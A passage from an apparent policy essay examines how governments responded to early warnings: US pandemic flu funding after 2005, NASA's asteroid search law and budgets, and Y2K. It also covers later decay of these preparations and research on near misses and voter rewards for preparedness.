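Most of the money went to vaccine because the United States could not make enough of it. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in chicken eggs, a method from the 1950s that takes many months and cannot expand quickly without more hens. The H5N1 vaccine also needed a much larger dose than ordinary flu vaccine. Only one company still made injectable flu vaccine there, and officials assumed that in a pandemic other countries would keep their own supplies. Officials hoped that growing the virus in vats of cells would provide enough vaccine for every American within six months of a pandemic's start.

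To cover those first six months, the government would buy enough of the existing H5N1 vaccine for 20 million people. It would not perfectly match whatever virus emerged, but it might save some lives. Officials planned to store this vaccine and wait, as Russell Alexander had suggested in 1976. They also wanted enough antiviral drugs to treat 81 million people, about a quarter of the population.

In a 2005 speech, President Bush asked for billions of dollars to prepare for a pandemic while saying there was no evidence that one was imminent, which is unusual for a president. He said the country had received "fair warning of this danger to our homeland" (White House, *President Outlines Pandemic Influenza Preparations and Response*, 2005).

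### What Congress provided

In November negotiators from the two houses dropped the Senate's $8 billion for avian flu. Some House conservatives had questioned it because they saw no sign that a pandemic was about to start, according to California Healthline's *Lawmakers Reject Funding for Avian Flu in Labor-HHS-Education Measure*. Congress still provided $3.8 billion in December, in a law that also paid for defence and hurricane repairs, and added $2.3 billion in June 2006. The total of $6.1 billion was about 85% of Bush's request.

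The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007) reports that the health department received $50 million specifically for pandemic flu in the 2004 budget year and $182 million in 2005. In 2006 it received almost $5.7 billion, about 31 times as much as the year before.

The health department published its detailed plan, with advice for states and hospitals, the day after Bush's speech. A plan for carrying out the strategy across the federal government followed in May 2006. In December 2006 Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which created an assistant secretary for preparedness and response in the health department. The act also set up the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which pays companies to develop drugs and vaccines that have few buyers outside an emergency.

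Bird flu clearly met the third condition for an anticipatory focusing event, a change in policy. In little more than a year, pandemic flu preparation got a strategy, billions of dollars and a law that created new permanent bodies. The asteroid survey had taken four years after the comet's impacts to get $3 million a year and an office.

### The response abroad

WHO had little money of its own for the response, but governments relied on its counts of confirmed cases to track the threat. To give WHO better information, President Bush announced an international partnership in September 2005. Its members promised to report outbreaks immediately and send virus samples to WHO, and 88 countries had joined by November. That month, officials from many countries met in Geneva to discuss pandemic flu, and in January 2006 donors meeting in Beijing pledged about $1.9 billion.

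The working paper *The International Response to Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* reports that more than $2 billion in public money backed the international effort. It describes how mass culls, poultry vaccination and market reorganisation affected the livelihoods of millions of people. It says donors concentrated on controlling outbreaks and gave too little attention to their causes, to poverty and to who would have access to the benefits. Farmers whose flocks the authorities killed suffered an immediate loss to reduce a risk that worried people in much richer countries.

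### Criticism of the priorities and of the gains to industry

Several critics thought the United States was spending too little on stopping the virus abroad, which accounted for only about 3.5% of the request. At a hearing in December 2005, Henry Hyde, the Republican chairman of the House committee on foreign affairs, quoted the strategy's statement that containing an outbreak overseas was the best way to protect Americans, and doubted that this share was enough. Tom Lantos, the committee's senior Democrat, called it "pitiful" and wanted at least twice as much, according to the House International Relations Committee's *Avian Flu* (2006). The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported a State Department estimate that about $280 million of the first $3.8 billion was going abroad. The share had doubled, but mainly because Congress had put off paying for much of the domestic programme.

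State and local health officials complained that Bush was offering them $100 million for pandemic planning while proposing to cut $130 million from their general preparedness grants. "Anybody can write a plan," said Rex Archer, who led their national association. "It's having the staffing to carry out the thing that's the problem." States would also have to pay 75% of the cost of 31 million courses of antiviral drugs. Harkin asked how Louisiana could find the money just after Katrina, and pointed out that the plan did not cover how hospitals would cope with a surge of patients. Leavitt's department replied in writing that a bioterrorism programme had been paying hospitals to prepare for that since 2002.

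Michael Osterholm, a Minnesota epidemiologist who had long campaigned for pandemic preparedness, thought the plan was a good start on drugs and vaccines but worried that people were mistaking a stockpile for preparedness. He said in *Bush asks $7.1 billion to prepare for flu pandemic* (CIDRAP News, 2005) that antiviral drugs help only if patients take them within two days of falling ill, which would be very hard to arrange during a pandemic. Leavitt largely agreed. He told the Senate that the drugs were "not the equivalent of preparation", and told a House panel that nobody had yet proved that Tamiflu, the best-known antiviral, worked against bird flu in people.

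The drug industry stood to gain a great deal. Vaccines, drugs and the means to make them accounted for about $6.1 billion of the $7.1 billion, and Venkayya said most of the vaccine money would go to "incentivize industry". Bush also wanted to protect manufacturers from lawsuits over pandemic vaccines, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Some lawmakers objected that this would leave people injured by a vaccine with almost no recourse, according to California Healthline's *Senate Leaders Consider Funding Mechanism for Pandemic Flu Plan* (2005). Their worry was reasonable, given the injuries of 1976. Congress passed a version of the protection along with the December funding.

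Companies had little reason to build factories for a vaccine they might never sell, so a government that wanted the capacity had to pay for it. The Nation's *Germ Boys and Yes Men* described the vaccine suppliers as "well-connected pharmaceutical companies" and the whole plan as a publicity campaign by an unpopular president. But favouritism does not explain the plan's main features, since the Senate's version, which both parties had supported, would also have sent most of its money to manufacturers. The plan's critics had a stronger case when they asked what taxpayers and injured patients would get in return.

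### What the counts of mentions show

Bird flu easily meets the first two conditions. People at the time could point to WHO's published cases, and no flu pandemic had struck the United States since 1968. But it fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly. H5N1 was not sudden, because eight years had passed since the Hong Kong outbreak, and flu experts had known of the danger long before the public did. Birkland therefore considered pandemic flu a different kind of problem, one that emerges slowly through indicators, while DeLeo extended the concept of a focusing event to cover it. The closed briefing suggests that the two views are compatible, because the indicator had been public for years but many senators took it seriously only after that single meeting.

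A 2021 study by DeLeo and colleagues linked about eight extra bird flu cases to a 32% rise in *Congressional Record* entries, which becomes about 37% on the log scale. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 9% to 73%, but Congress seems to have paid more attention as cases rose.

The study found no statistically significant effect of bird flu on stories in the *New York Times*. It estimated an increase of about 16%, with a margin of error from a fall of 17% to a rise of 61%. That range overlaps heavily with the one for Congress, so the two effects could easily have been the same size, and the results don't show that Congress noticed bird flu before the press did or without its help. For SARS, a new respiratory virus that spread to nearly 30 countries in 2003, the study did find a significant effect on the newspaper's coverage.

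The study measures attention, so it cannot show why Congress voted for the money. It also accounts only for case counts, although other things, including Hurricane Katrina, might have made Congress think about disease in 2005.

### Katrina, SARS and other causes

Katrina struck the Gulf coast on 29 August 2005, a month before the Senate's first flu vote. The federal government's slow response embarrassed the administration, and politicians of both parties linked it to preparing for pandemic flu. Bill Frist, the Republican leader in the Senate, said people had seen on television that "the government wasn't there in times of need". Harkin said that after Katrina the administration could no longer ask Congress to trust it. Irwin Redlener, who ran a disaster preparedness centre at Columbia University, called the new interest in flu a "post-Katrina effect". One member of a House panel attacked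 the flu plan for giving a key role to the agencies that had failed in New Orleans, according to Government Executive's *Administration avian flu plan questioned by House panel* (2005).

The amounts fit this explanation. In July, before the hurricane, the administration asked for an extra $150 million for flu, and in November it asked for 47 times as much. The budget work had begun in the spring, but the draft could have grown a good deal after August. Bird flu also reached Europe that autumn, so the hurricane may not explain the whole increase.

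Still, Katrina does not explain why Congress chose flu. A hurricane gives a government reasons to repair levees and reform its disaster agency, but no reason to propose spending $2.8 billion on cell-based vaccines. Congress chose flu because of H5N1, and the measures came from the old drafts and the Senate's bills. Katrina probably made officials more afraid of failing to prepare for a disaster that experts had predicted, which would have led them to spend more, and sooner.

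SARS played a smaller part. It infected more than 8,000 people, killed nearly 800 and by one estimate cost the Asia-Pacific region $40 billion. Bush called it a "preview" of the disruption that a flu pandemic could cause. But Congress gave the health department only $232 million for pandemic flu in the next two budget years, so SARS alone was not enough to bring large spending. The administration had made its first request in February 2003, before most people had heard of SARS and before H5N1 returned. It asked for $100 million, and Congress granted half.

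A vaccine shortage at home did more to determine what the money bought. In October 2004 production problems closed a plant that supplied half of the country's injectable flu vaccine, which showed how fragile the supply was. Specter recalled that even that year "we had to do handstands" to get $10 million to help keep the only domestic plant open. Many of Bush's senior officials had also been in office during the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, which made it easier for them to take unlikely disasters seriously.

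On the fourth condition, H5N1 was probably necessary for the American plan to come when it did. For years, senior officials rejected drafts of the plan and funding stayed small, until bird flu was killing people. Hurricane Katrina probably accounts for part of the plan's size and speed, which weakens the case as an example of a government acting without a disaster, even though Katrina was a different kind of disaster.

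Other governments ordered flu drugs without first being embarrassed by a hurricane. By 29 September 2005, Britain, France, Norway, Portugal, Switzerland, Finland and New Zealand had ordered enough Tamiflu for up to 40% of their people, according to a sponsor of the Senate's amendment. They had seen much the same reports of H5N1 as the Americans, and they placed their orders when the United States had no more than a small stockpile.

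## How long the preparations lasted

The Tamiflu that governments ordered in 2005 had a shelf life of a few years, after which someone had to test it, replace it or throw it away. Other results of the early warnings lasted longer, and a few are still in use. A signal can leave four kinds of thing behind:

- *Attention*, the interest of officials, legislators and the press, which Downs expected to fade.
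- *One-off money*, an emergency payment that buys something but does not come again the next year.
- A *standing organisation*, an office with staff and a regular budget.
- A *legal duty*, a task that a statute gives to someone and that remains until legislators repeal it or let it expire.

Governments don't always give preparations both a lasting commitment and money. NASA had a legal duty to look for smaller asteroids years before it had the money to do so. The US government bought a large stock of masks but made no firm arrangement to replace them.

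### The asteroid law of 2005

Astronomers were well on the way to finding the kilometre-sized asteroids when Congress passed a law in 2005 that gave NASA a much harder task. NASA had to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than 140 metres across by the end of 2020. There are about 25,000 of these, and The Washington Times (2026) describes them as capable of demolishing cities.

NASA had not asked for a search for smaller asteroids. According to the House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005), Edward Weiler, the agency's head of space science, told a hearing in 2002 that setting a goal for one would be premature. He also thought NASA should have no part in any search from the ground. Dana Rohrabacher, who had complained in 1998 that NASA was underfunding the first search, introduced the bill anyway in 2004. It did not pass, so he reintroduced it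 the next year. The committee justified the bill by citing recent press accounts of asteroids passing close to the Earth, and did not mention the comet of 1994.

The committee's version would have authorised spending of $20 million in each of the first two years, but would not have provided the money. Dreier (2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*) notes that Congress specified no funding for the new duty. For five years NASA kept spending about $4 million a year, less than the travel budget for its headquarters staff.

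The money came later and for other reasons. Dreier, chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, noticed that the first two big increases coincided with plans to send astronauts to an asteroid. In 2010 the Obama administration cancelled a planned return to the Moon and proposed raising the asteroid search budget from $3.8 million to about $20 million, partly because people might visit asteroids. The request for 2014 doubled that figure. By then NASA hoped to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon, and first had to find a suitable one.

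In February 2013, an 18-metre object exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than 1,000 people. *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* credits the explosion with spurring interest in the threat. Dreier doubts that it caused the 2014 increase, because the White House had settled its budget request before the explosion. Congress still had to vote on that request, so the explosion may have made the money easier to get.

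The next large increase paid for the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a spacecraft designed to crash into an asteroid and change its path. Congress began funding DART before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier, who supports the programme and has no motive to belittle it, suspects this was because the Maryland laboratory that managed DART had no other planetary mission coming.

The figures below are in millions of dollars. Those from 2024 onwards come from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025), and the last four are White House proposals from 2025, not amounts Congress provided.

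| Budget year | NASA's planetary defence budget | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | Dreier |
| 2012 | 20.4 | Dreier |
| 2014 | 40.5 | Dreier |
| 2016 | 50 | Dreier |
| 2019 | 157 | Dreier |
| 2024 | 296.7 | NASA |
| 2026 (proposed) | 304.2 | NASA |
| 2027 (proposed) | 346.3 | NASA |
| 2028 (proposed) | 81.0 | NASA |
| 2030 (proposed) | 74.0 | NASA |

Nearly all of the drop in 2028 comes from finishing a single space telescope, NEO Surveyor, which took $255.7 million of the 2024 total. Everything else, including the searches from the ground, cost $41 million in 2024, and the White House proposed $41 million for 2030. The regular search has therefore survived but not grown, since NASA spent almost exactly the same amount in 2014 and prices rose by about a third in the following decade.

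### Why NASA missed the deadline

By April 2025, more than four years after the deadline, astronomers had found about 45% of the 140-metre objects, up from 24% in September 2014, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). An undated NASA bulletin lists 11,373 found and an estimated 14,000 remaining, which also works out to 45%. At the 2014–2025 pace of roughly two percentage points a year, NASA would reach 90% in the late 2040s.

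Amy Mainzer, the astronomer who leads NEO Surveyor, told a House hearing that NASA missed the target because it lacked sensitive enough telescopes, according to the Space Foundation's *U.S. House Committee on Science Space and Technology Space and Aeronautics Subcommittee* (2025). The inspector general blames inadequate funding. Both describe the same failure, since a sensitive enough telescope costs over a billion dollars and NASA did not commit to building one until 2022.

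Part of the difficulty was that NASA, the agency responsible for the search, had other interests. Its science directorate exists mainly to make discoveries, and searching for asteroids that might hit the Earth is closer to running a weather service. The search has to compete for money with missions to Mars. In July 2023 one of NASA's policy offices drafted a study of how the agency organised this work. The study was not released because its writers expected senior managers to resist it, and in March 2025 NASA announced that it was closing that office.

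NASA founded its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, after an audit found a single manager running a loose collection of projects. In May 2025 the office had one full-time civil servant. Part-time staff brought the total to the equivalent of about three full-time people, which is very few for an office with 42 assigned tasks and a budget in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

### A deflected asteroid and a well-handled scare

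Even so, the programme can now do things nobody could do in 1998. In September 2022 the DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, at 14,000 miles an hour (22,500 km/h) and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. This was the first time anyone had deliberately changed an asteroid's path to test a defence. No spacecraft is ready to do this again, so the method would help only against an asteroid that astronomers found years before it was due to hit.

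The asteroid 2024 YR4 tested the warning system. Astronomers discovered it at the end of 2024 and estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres across, with a small chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. The estimated chance of an impact usually falls to zero within days, but this time it rose. In January 2025 it passed 1%, the level at which NASA has to notify the White House, Congress, other agencies and the United Nations. "Everything that we've been preparing started happening," NASA's acting planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, told The Space Review. More observations in February reduced the estimate to almost zero.

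During the scare over 1997 XF11, one astronomer publicly announced a possible collision and withdrew the announcement a day later. In 2025 the odds were public throughout, and officials knew whom to tell and when. As late as 2014, sixteen years after the first scare, NASA's inspector general found that the agency still had no official procedure for notifying anyone, though it had begun holding joint exercises with the federal disaster agency in 2013.

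### The telescope that is supposed to finish the search

NEO Surveyor will look for the heat that asteroids give off, so it can find dark ones and some that the Sun's glare hides from telescopes on the ground. Mainzer expects it to bring the total to 90% within 10 to 12 years, or around 2040, about twenty years late.

NASA's delays raised the cost of the Near-Earth Object Surveyor. The project needed $174.2 million for 2023 but got $90 million, so its managers had to postpone work and renegotiate contracts. The estimated cost rose from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and the launch slipped from 2026 to no later than June 2028. In May 2026, NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) gave a launch date of no earlier than September 2027. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in mid-2026 that the project was within its cost and schedule limits but had little money in reserve.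 Faults in the detector system had used up some of the spare time. The spacecraft's sunshade was ready by late October, according to NASA (2026).

The telescope has also survived a proposal to cut NASA's science budget by 46%. The White House's request for 2027 funded NEO Surveyor while reducing research across the board, according to The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*. Villafranca (2026), in *FY2027 Appropriations Update*, reports that a House committee recommended $283.7 million for the telescope. On 12 November 2026 a Senate subcommittee proposed $24.9 billion for all of NASA, compared with the $18.8 billion requested, but neither chamber had yet passed its bill, according to Smith (2026), in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*. The 2005 law may have helped to protect the project, but the request also spared two other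 large missions close to launch that no such law requires, so being nearly finished was probably enough.

### The wrong flu

The flu plans faced their first test in April 2009, less than four years after President Bush's speech. The planners had expected a bird virus from Asia, but this was a new H1N1 strain that had passed to people from pigs, probably in Mexico. American doctors first identified it in two children in southern California. The strategy had heavily emphasized containing an outbreak abroad, which was impossible once the virus was spreading in the United States.

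Much of what the government had bought was still useful. It sent the states 11 million courses of antiviral drugs, about a quarter of its stock, and around 85 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out small particles. State officials had written plans and practised them. But the stored H5N1 vaccine did not protect anyone against H1N1, and the money spent on faster vaccine production had not yet sped it up. Manufacturers grew the 2009 vaccine in eggs. In August, officials expected about 45 million doses by the middle of October, but they had fewer than 15 million by then, and infections peaked later that month.

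The CDC later estimated that about 12,500 Americans died. That was far below even the lower figure of 100,000 in Michael Leavitt's briefing to senators, so the pandemic was a mild test, but it was still expensive. In June 2009 Congress provided another $7.65 billion in emergency money, more than Bush had requested for the entire plan. The investment in cell-based vaccines eventually led to a factory in North Carolina, and in 2012 regulators approved a seasonal flu vaccine made that way.

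### Masks, grants and COVID-19

The government hardly replaced the masks. At the start of 2020 its stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, many of them expired. That was about 0.3% of the 3.5 billion the health department thought the country might need in a severe pandemic. The stockpile's managers had roughly $500 million a year to spend and gave priority to drugs and vaccines against anthrax and smallpox. Those products had hardly any other buyers, so their makers depended on the government and lobbied it. Ordinary masks came from factories in Asia that had many other customers.

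Regular grants also shrank, and Rex Archer's complaint in 2005 that anybody could write a plan but few could staff it proved accurate. Without adjusting for inflation, the main federal grant for state and local emergency preparedness fell from about $940 million in the early 2000s to $675 million in 2020, and the one for hospitals fell from about $515 million to about $275 million. Both programmes grew out of the terrorist attacks of 2001, not the flu plan. The separate $600 million for state pandemic planning in the 2006 budget had run out by the end of the 2000s.

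Officials knew about many of the gaps. Between January and August 2019, the health department led an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu from China that killed 586,000 Americans. Participants could not agree on who was in charge, and states struggled to get supplies. The first reports of COVID-19 came four months after the exercise ended.

The most useful remnant of the 2005 effort was an organisation, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which Congress had created in 2006. Its staff knew how to pay companies to develop vaccines. In April 2020 it committed up to $483 million to Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, and it then helped to run the much larger programme that followed. Americans were getting the first doses by December. Unlike the stored H5N1 vaccine, the Authority could be used against a disease that was unknown in 2006, because it could sign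 new contracts. It deserves only part of the credit, since most of the money was new and other agencies had paid for much of the underlying science.

### Bird flu again

H5N1 began spreading among American dairy cattle in 2024, and by early 2025 it had infected about 70 people in the United States, one of whom died. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the health department awarded Moderna about $590 million to develop flu vaccines with messenger RNA, including one against H5N1. The department's new leaders cancelled the award in May. In August they wound down 22 messenger RNA projects worth nearly $500 million, most of them for respiratory viruses.

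Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that these vaccines protect poorly against such infections. His department put $500 million into a different method, which uses whole inactivated viruses and, it hopes, will work against many strains. Critics replied that manufacturers can redesign a messenger RNA vaccine in weeks. Bush had also wanted speed from cell-based production twenty years earlier. The critics have the better case on speed, since the 2009 vaccine showed the harm a delay of a few weeks can do. An international foundation later offered Moderna up to $54 million to continue its H5N1 trials.

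The Authority carried out the cancellations itself. A standing organisation can outlive the policy that created it and then work for the opposite one.

Statutes gave little protection either. After COVID-19, Congress passed a law creating a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but by the middle of 2025 the office had almost no staff. Parts of the 2006 preparedness act had lapsed in September 2023, after Congress failed to renew them. COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans by then, so preparations that governments make after a disaster can fade just as fast as those they make before one.

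### Whether Y2K's closures were decay

President Clinton's Y2K council, the Senate's special committee and the International Y2K Cooperation Center had all closed by the spring of 2000. Attention and money disappeared within the same few months, so the Y2K preparations seem to have faded faster than those in the other two cases.

The Y2K bodies closed mostly because their work was finished. They existed to get computer systems past a date, and once it had passed there was little reason to keep Koskinen's staff in place. The asteroid search may one day be finished for the largest objects too, since astronomers have found 874 of an estimated 924 and the orbits of most will stay predictable for decades. Preparing for flu is never finished because new strains keep appearing, so when a government lets its masks expire, the danger is as large as before.

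Some of the Y2K work remained useful after the repairs were done. In CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?*, one veteran of the work said the lasting lessons were to plan for disasters and interruptions, and to document systems. Many organisations had made their first complete list of the software they ran, though such a list goes out of date as soon as someone installs a new program. After the attacks of September 2001, some New York firms reportedly recovered faster because they had built backup sites for Y2K. This evidence is thin because it rests mostly on what people remembered years later.

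The work was not quite complete, because windowing, the cheaper repair, only postponed some of the faults. In late 2019 the software company Splunk told its customers to install a correction because its product would stop recognising two-digit years on 1 January 2020. Many older programs face another date problem in 2038. They store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in a format whose largest value is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647, and the count will reach that limit on 19 January 2038. Congress held its first Y2K hearing about four years before the deadline, and the same lead time would put a first hearing on the 2038 problem in about 2034.

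### What helped a preparation survive

Three cases are too few to separate the possible causes, especially since most of the evidence comes from one country. Changes within each case are more informative because they show what happened when one possible cause appeared without the others.

A measurable target did very little on its own, but it gave auditors a standard to hold NASA to. A 2005 law set the agency a numerical target and a deadline, yet for the next five years NASA had about $4 million a year for the work. In 2020 the inspector general recommended that NASA ask for the money to meet the target, and NASA agreed. In 2022 Congress told the agency to give the NEO Surveyor telescope priority and to report every year until it reaches 90%. GAO still lists the 2005 law as the source of the telescope's requirements. By contrast, the inspector general criticised NASA's goal to "increase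 NASA contributions to international cooperation" because no one could tell whether the agency had met it. There was also no legal minimum for the number of masks in 2019, so no one could be held to one.

A small, steady cost helps a programme survive, but a budget that is easy to overlook may be too small for the job. The asteroid search lasted through years when money was short partly because it cost too little to be worth cutting. The stockpile brought a large bill every time a product expired, and politicians get little thanks for paying to replace old stock.

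Professional supporters seem to have mattered more. Astronomers kept asking for the search even when nothing had happened recently, so they had a plan ready when money became available for other reasons. Makers of anthrax vaccine did the same for their part of the stockpile. No comparable group pushed for masks. Such supporters also skew what lasts toward preparations that somebody wants to supply, which may not be the most useful ones.

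Repeated reminders are the least reliable of the four. NASA counted 172 times in one recent year that asteroids passed closer than the Moon, and hardly anyone noticed. The 2009 flu outbreak used up most of the stockpiled N95 respirators and brought emergency money for that outbreak, but no permanent fund to restock. A reminder probably helps most when a project is already waiting for money, as several were when the Chelyabinsk meteor exploded in 2013.

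The asteroid programme's next focusing event will come in April 2029, when Apophis, an asteroid about 1,100 feet (340 metres) across, will pass within 20,000 miles (32,000 kilometres) of the Earth without hitting it. It will be visible to the naked eye, and the inspector general sees the flyby as a chance to win support for planetary defence. Under the White House's 2025 plan, the programme's budget would have fallen by three quarters a year before the flyby, and no new mission would follow NEO Surveyor.

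## Why some warnings move policy and most do not

People remember the comet impacts on Jupiter, the year 2000 problem and the bird flu of 2005 as early warnings because governments acted on them. A warning that nobody acts on leaves no programme or budget behind, and hardly anyone remembers it ten years later. These three cases therefore cannot show how often warnings lead to action, since they would look the same whether governments had received ten warnings in those years or three hundred.

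The three cases also do little to show *why* warnings work. In each case, determined specialists backed the warning and some kind of solution existed on paper. These factors explain the response only if ignored warnings tended to lack them, which nobody can check without looking at some ignored warnings.

American officials did little after the 1997 bird flu outbreak in Hong Kong, yet eight years later the same virus led Congress to spend billions. The kind of danger was the same both times, so the difference might instead be due to the rising case count, the virus's arrival in Europe and Hurricane Katrina.

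DeLeo and colleagues note that even among real disasters, many fail to set off the mobilisation that usually comes with a change of agenda. Warnings in which nobody is harmed presumably fail more often, but no one keeps a list of them, so their failure rate is unknown. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who gets a warning and can count everyone who ignores it.

### Why a narrow escape can reassure people

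Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have run such experiments on near misses for years. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which only chance had prevented failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from the failed manager's.

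In the next set of experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. Those who had information about earlier near misses chose the riskier one more often than those without that information.

A homeowner can reasonably feel somewhat safer after a hurricane passes and does no damage. Suppose the homeowner thinks a passing hurricane has either a 10% or a 50% chance of flooding the house, and considers the two figures equally likely to be right, which gives an average of 30%. If a hurricane passes and the house stays dry, Bayes' rule reduces the probability that the 50% figure is right from a half to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.45), or about 36%, and the average falls to 24%. But if the storm was heading straight for the house and turned away at the last moment, the homeowner has learned nothing about how well the house would withstand a flood.

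Dillon and Tinsley concluded that their participants felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of a disaster. If they are right, giving officials a more accurate probability may not help much, because officials may accept the number and still not feel worried.

Expertise did little to stop people from becoming less cautious after a near miss. In experiments that Newswise described in 2011, members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters decided how much flood insurance to buy. Those who had narrowly escaped flood damage bought less than those who hadn't, and some bought none. In a similar experiment about an approaching hurricane, both the public and the specialists were less willing to evacuate if they had escaped an earlier disaster by chance.

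Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested how people respond to near misses in three situations: households deciding whether to flee a hurricane, Caribbean cruises during hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risk after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

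Dillon calls a near miss *resilient* when it reassures people that the system can cope, and *vulnerable* when it alarms them. The same near miss can be either. *Close encounters*, Dillon's summary of the research, attributes the difference largely to whether people have information about the harm that nearly occurred. *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness* (Dillon, Tinsley and Burns, 2014) likewise found that how people interpreted a near miss affected both how much risk they perceived and how they prepared.

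People also differ in how readily they treat a near miss as a warning. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire that measures this. Its developers tried 21 questions on 298 people, kept the best ten, and could use the answers to predict how people would respond to an imagined near miss. According to AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely seeing near misses as warnings before anything bad has happened.

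These results help explain why the nuclear industry could present Three Mile Island as a resilient near miss, while nobody could do the same for the asteroid 1989 FC. The Y2K clock tests were even harder to dismiss because they let managers see the failure they were supposed to prevent.

The experiments tested individuals, mostly with imaginary choices, and real behaviour can differ. Dillon cites a field study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the wasted journey played only a minor role in their decisions about leaving again. Governments also decide in groups, and Dillon says researchers have yet to study what happens when an escape reassures some members of a group and alarms others.

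Tinsley observes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses that organisations could have learned from. That is a good reason to investigate near misses, but the observation has the same selection problem as the three successful warnings, in reverse. Investigators look for near misses after a disaster and seldom count those that weren't followed by one, so the observation does not show how alarming a typical near miss should be.

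### What voters reward

Politicians who do take a warning seriously have another reason to hesitate. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in all 3,141 American counties from 1988 to 2004. It separated relief, which was mostly direct payments such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, which included flood protection and training for firefighters. It compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so a county that always votes Republican, or a year when the whole country turned against the president, would not distort the result.

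Voters rewarded the president's party for relief. On average, they showed no response at all to preparedness spending.

Healy and Malhotra estimate that an average dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of disaster damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. Even voters who cared about nothing beyond the next election would have gained from preparedness, so impatience alone can't explain their indifference to it.

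Healy and Malhotra suggest several other reasons. A relief cheque goes to a particular person, while a stronger levee protects everyone behind it, including those who voted for the other side. News crews film rescues more readily than drainage works. The president who funded the levee may have left office by the time a flood tests it. Voters also cannot see how bad the flood would have been without the levee, and defenders of the Y2K preparations faced the same difficulty on 1 January 2000.

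The $15 is an average for particular American programmes against natural hazards such as floods. It can't be assumed to apply to asteroids or pandemics, where a government may spend for decades before the danger arrives. Nor does it show that the next dollar would have saved as much, since governments tend to build the most useful defences first.

Later research suggests that voters do care about preparedness. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) reports a national survey experiment that found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. Legislators typically assume that the public prefers relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the same research, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

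Both findings could be true. Survey respondents are told about preparedness before they give an opinion of it, whereas voters first have to notice that it exists. If this explains the difference, a politician could gain votes from preparedness by talking about it more, and a dramatic warning provides an occasion to do so. But until somebody shows this happening in real elections, the results from 3,141 counties are better evidence of how people vote than survey answers are.

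Politicians do respond to such incentives. Healy and Malhotra cite an estimate by Garrett and Sobel that political considerations, rather than need, accounted for nearly half of federal disaster relief payments. It may be relevant that Bill Clinton set up the Y2K council and George W. Bush asked for the flu money in their second terms, when neither could run again. But two cases are very weak evidence, and both presidents' parties still wanted to win the next election. The Y2K work also depended less on voters, since auditors and regulators were pressing for it.

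### Why one event is seldom enough

A single event rarely opens a policy window. DeLeo and colleagues take this from O'Donovan (2017), who found that windows open as people accumulate experience of the problems that events reveal. Events in neighbouring places can also count. A town that has never flooded may tighten its building rules because the next town down the river has flooded three times.

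Two of the three successful warnings fit this well. The asteroid search required three events over nine years, and the flu plans followed scattered bird flu cases, SARS and a vaccine shortage. Y2K fits less well, because its early failures were trivial and most of the pressure to prepare came from the approaching date.

Almost any event has forerunners if someone looks back far enough, so finding them is weak evidence that warnings have a cumulative effect. Stronger evidence would be a fourth event that moved policy more than an identical first one. Comparing bird flu in 1997 and 2005 comes close, but the later outbreak was also larger.

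Events have a cumulative effect on policy only if someone remembers them. In *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland (2005) compares American policy on earthquakes and hurricanes, both of which had killed people repeatedly. California passed a law on school construction after the 1933 Long Beach earthquake, and laws on hospitals and building near faults after the 1971 San Fernando earthquake. The United States has had a national programme to reduce earthquake damage since 1977. Hurricanes had no equivalent until Congress created a wind hazard programme in 2004, and Birkland found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that changed a state's policies as much as the earthquakes had.

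Earthquakes differed from hurricanes mainly in having a large community of seismologists and engineers. They had founded a professional society in 1906, and in the quieter decades they studied past earthquakes and kept asking for a national programme. Witnesses at congressional hearings that weren't about a particular earthquake talked mostly about that programme, while those at the equivalent hurricane hearings talked about relief. Birkland calls disaster policy a "policy without publics", meaning that few ordinary people campaign for it, so it advances only where experts campaign for it.

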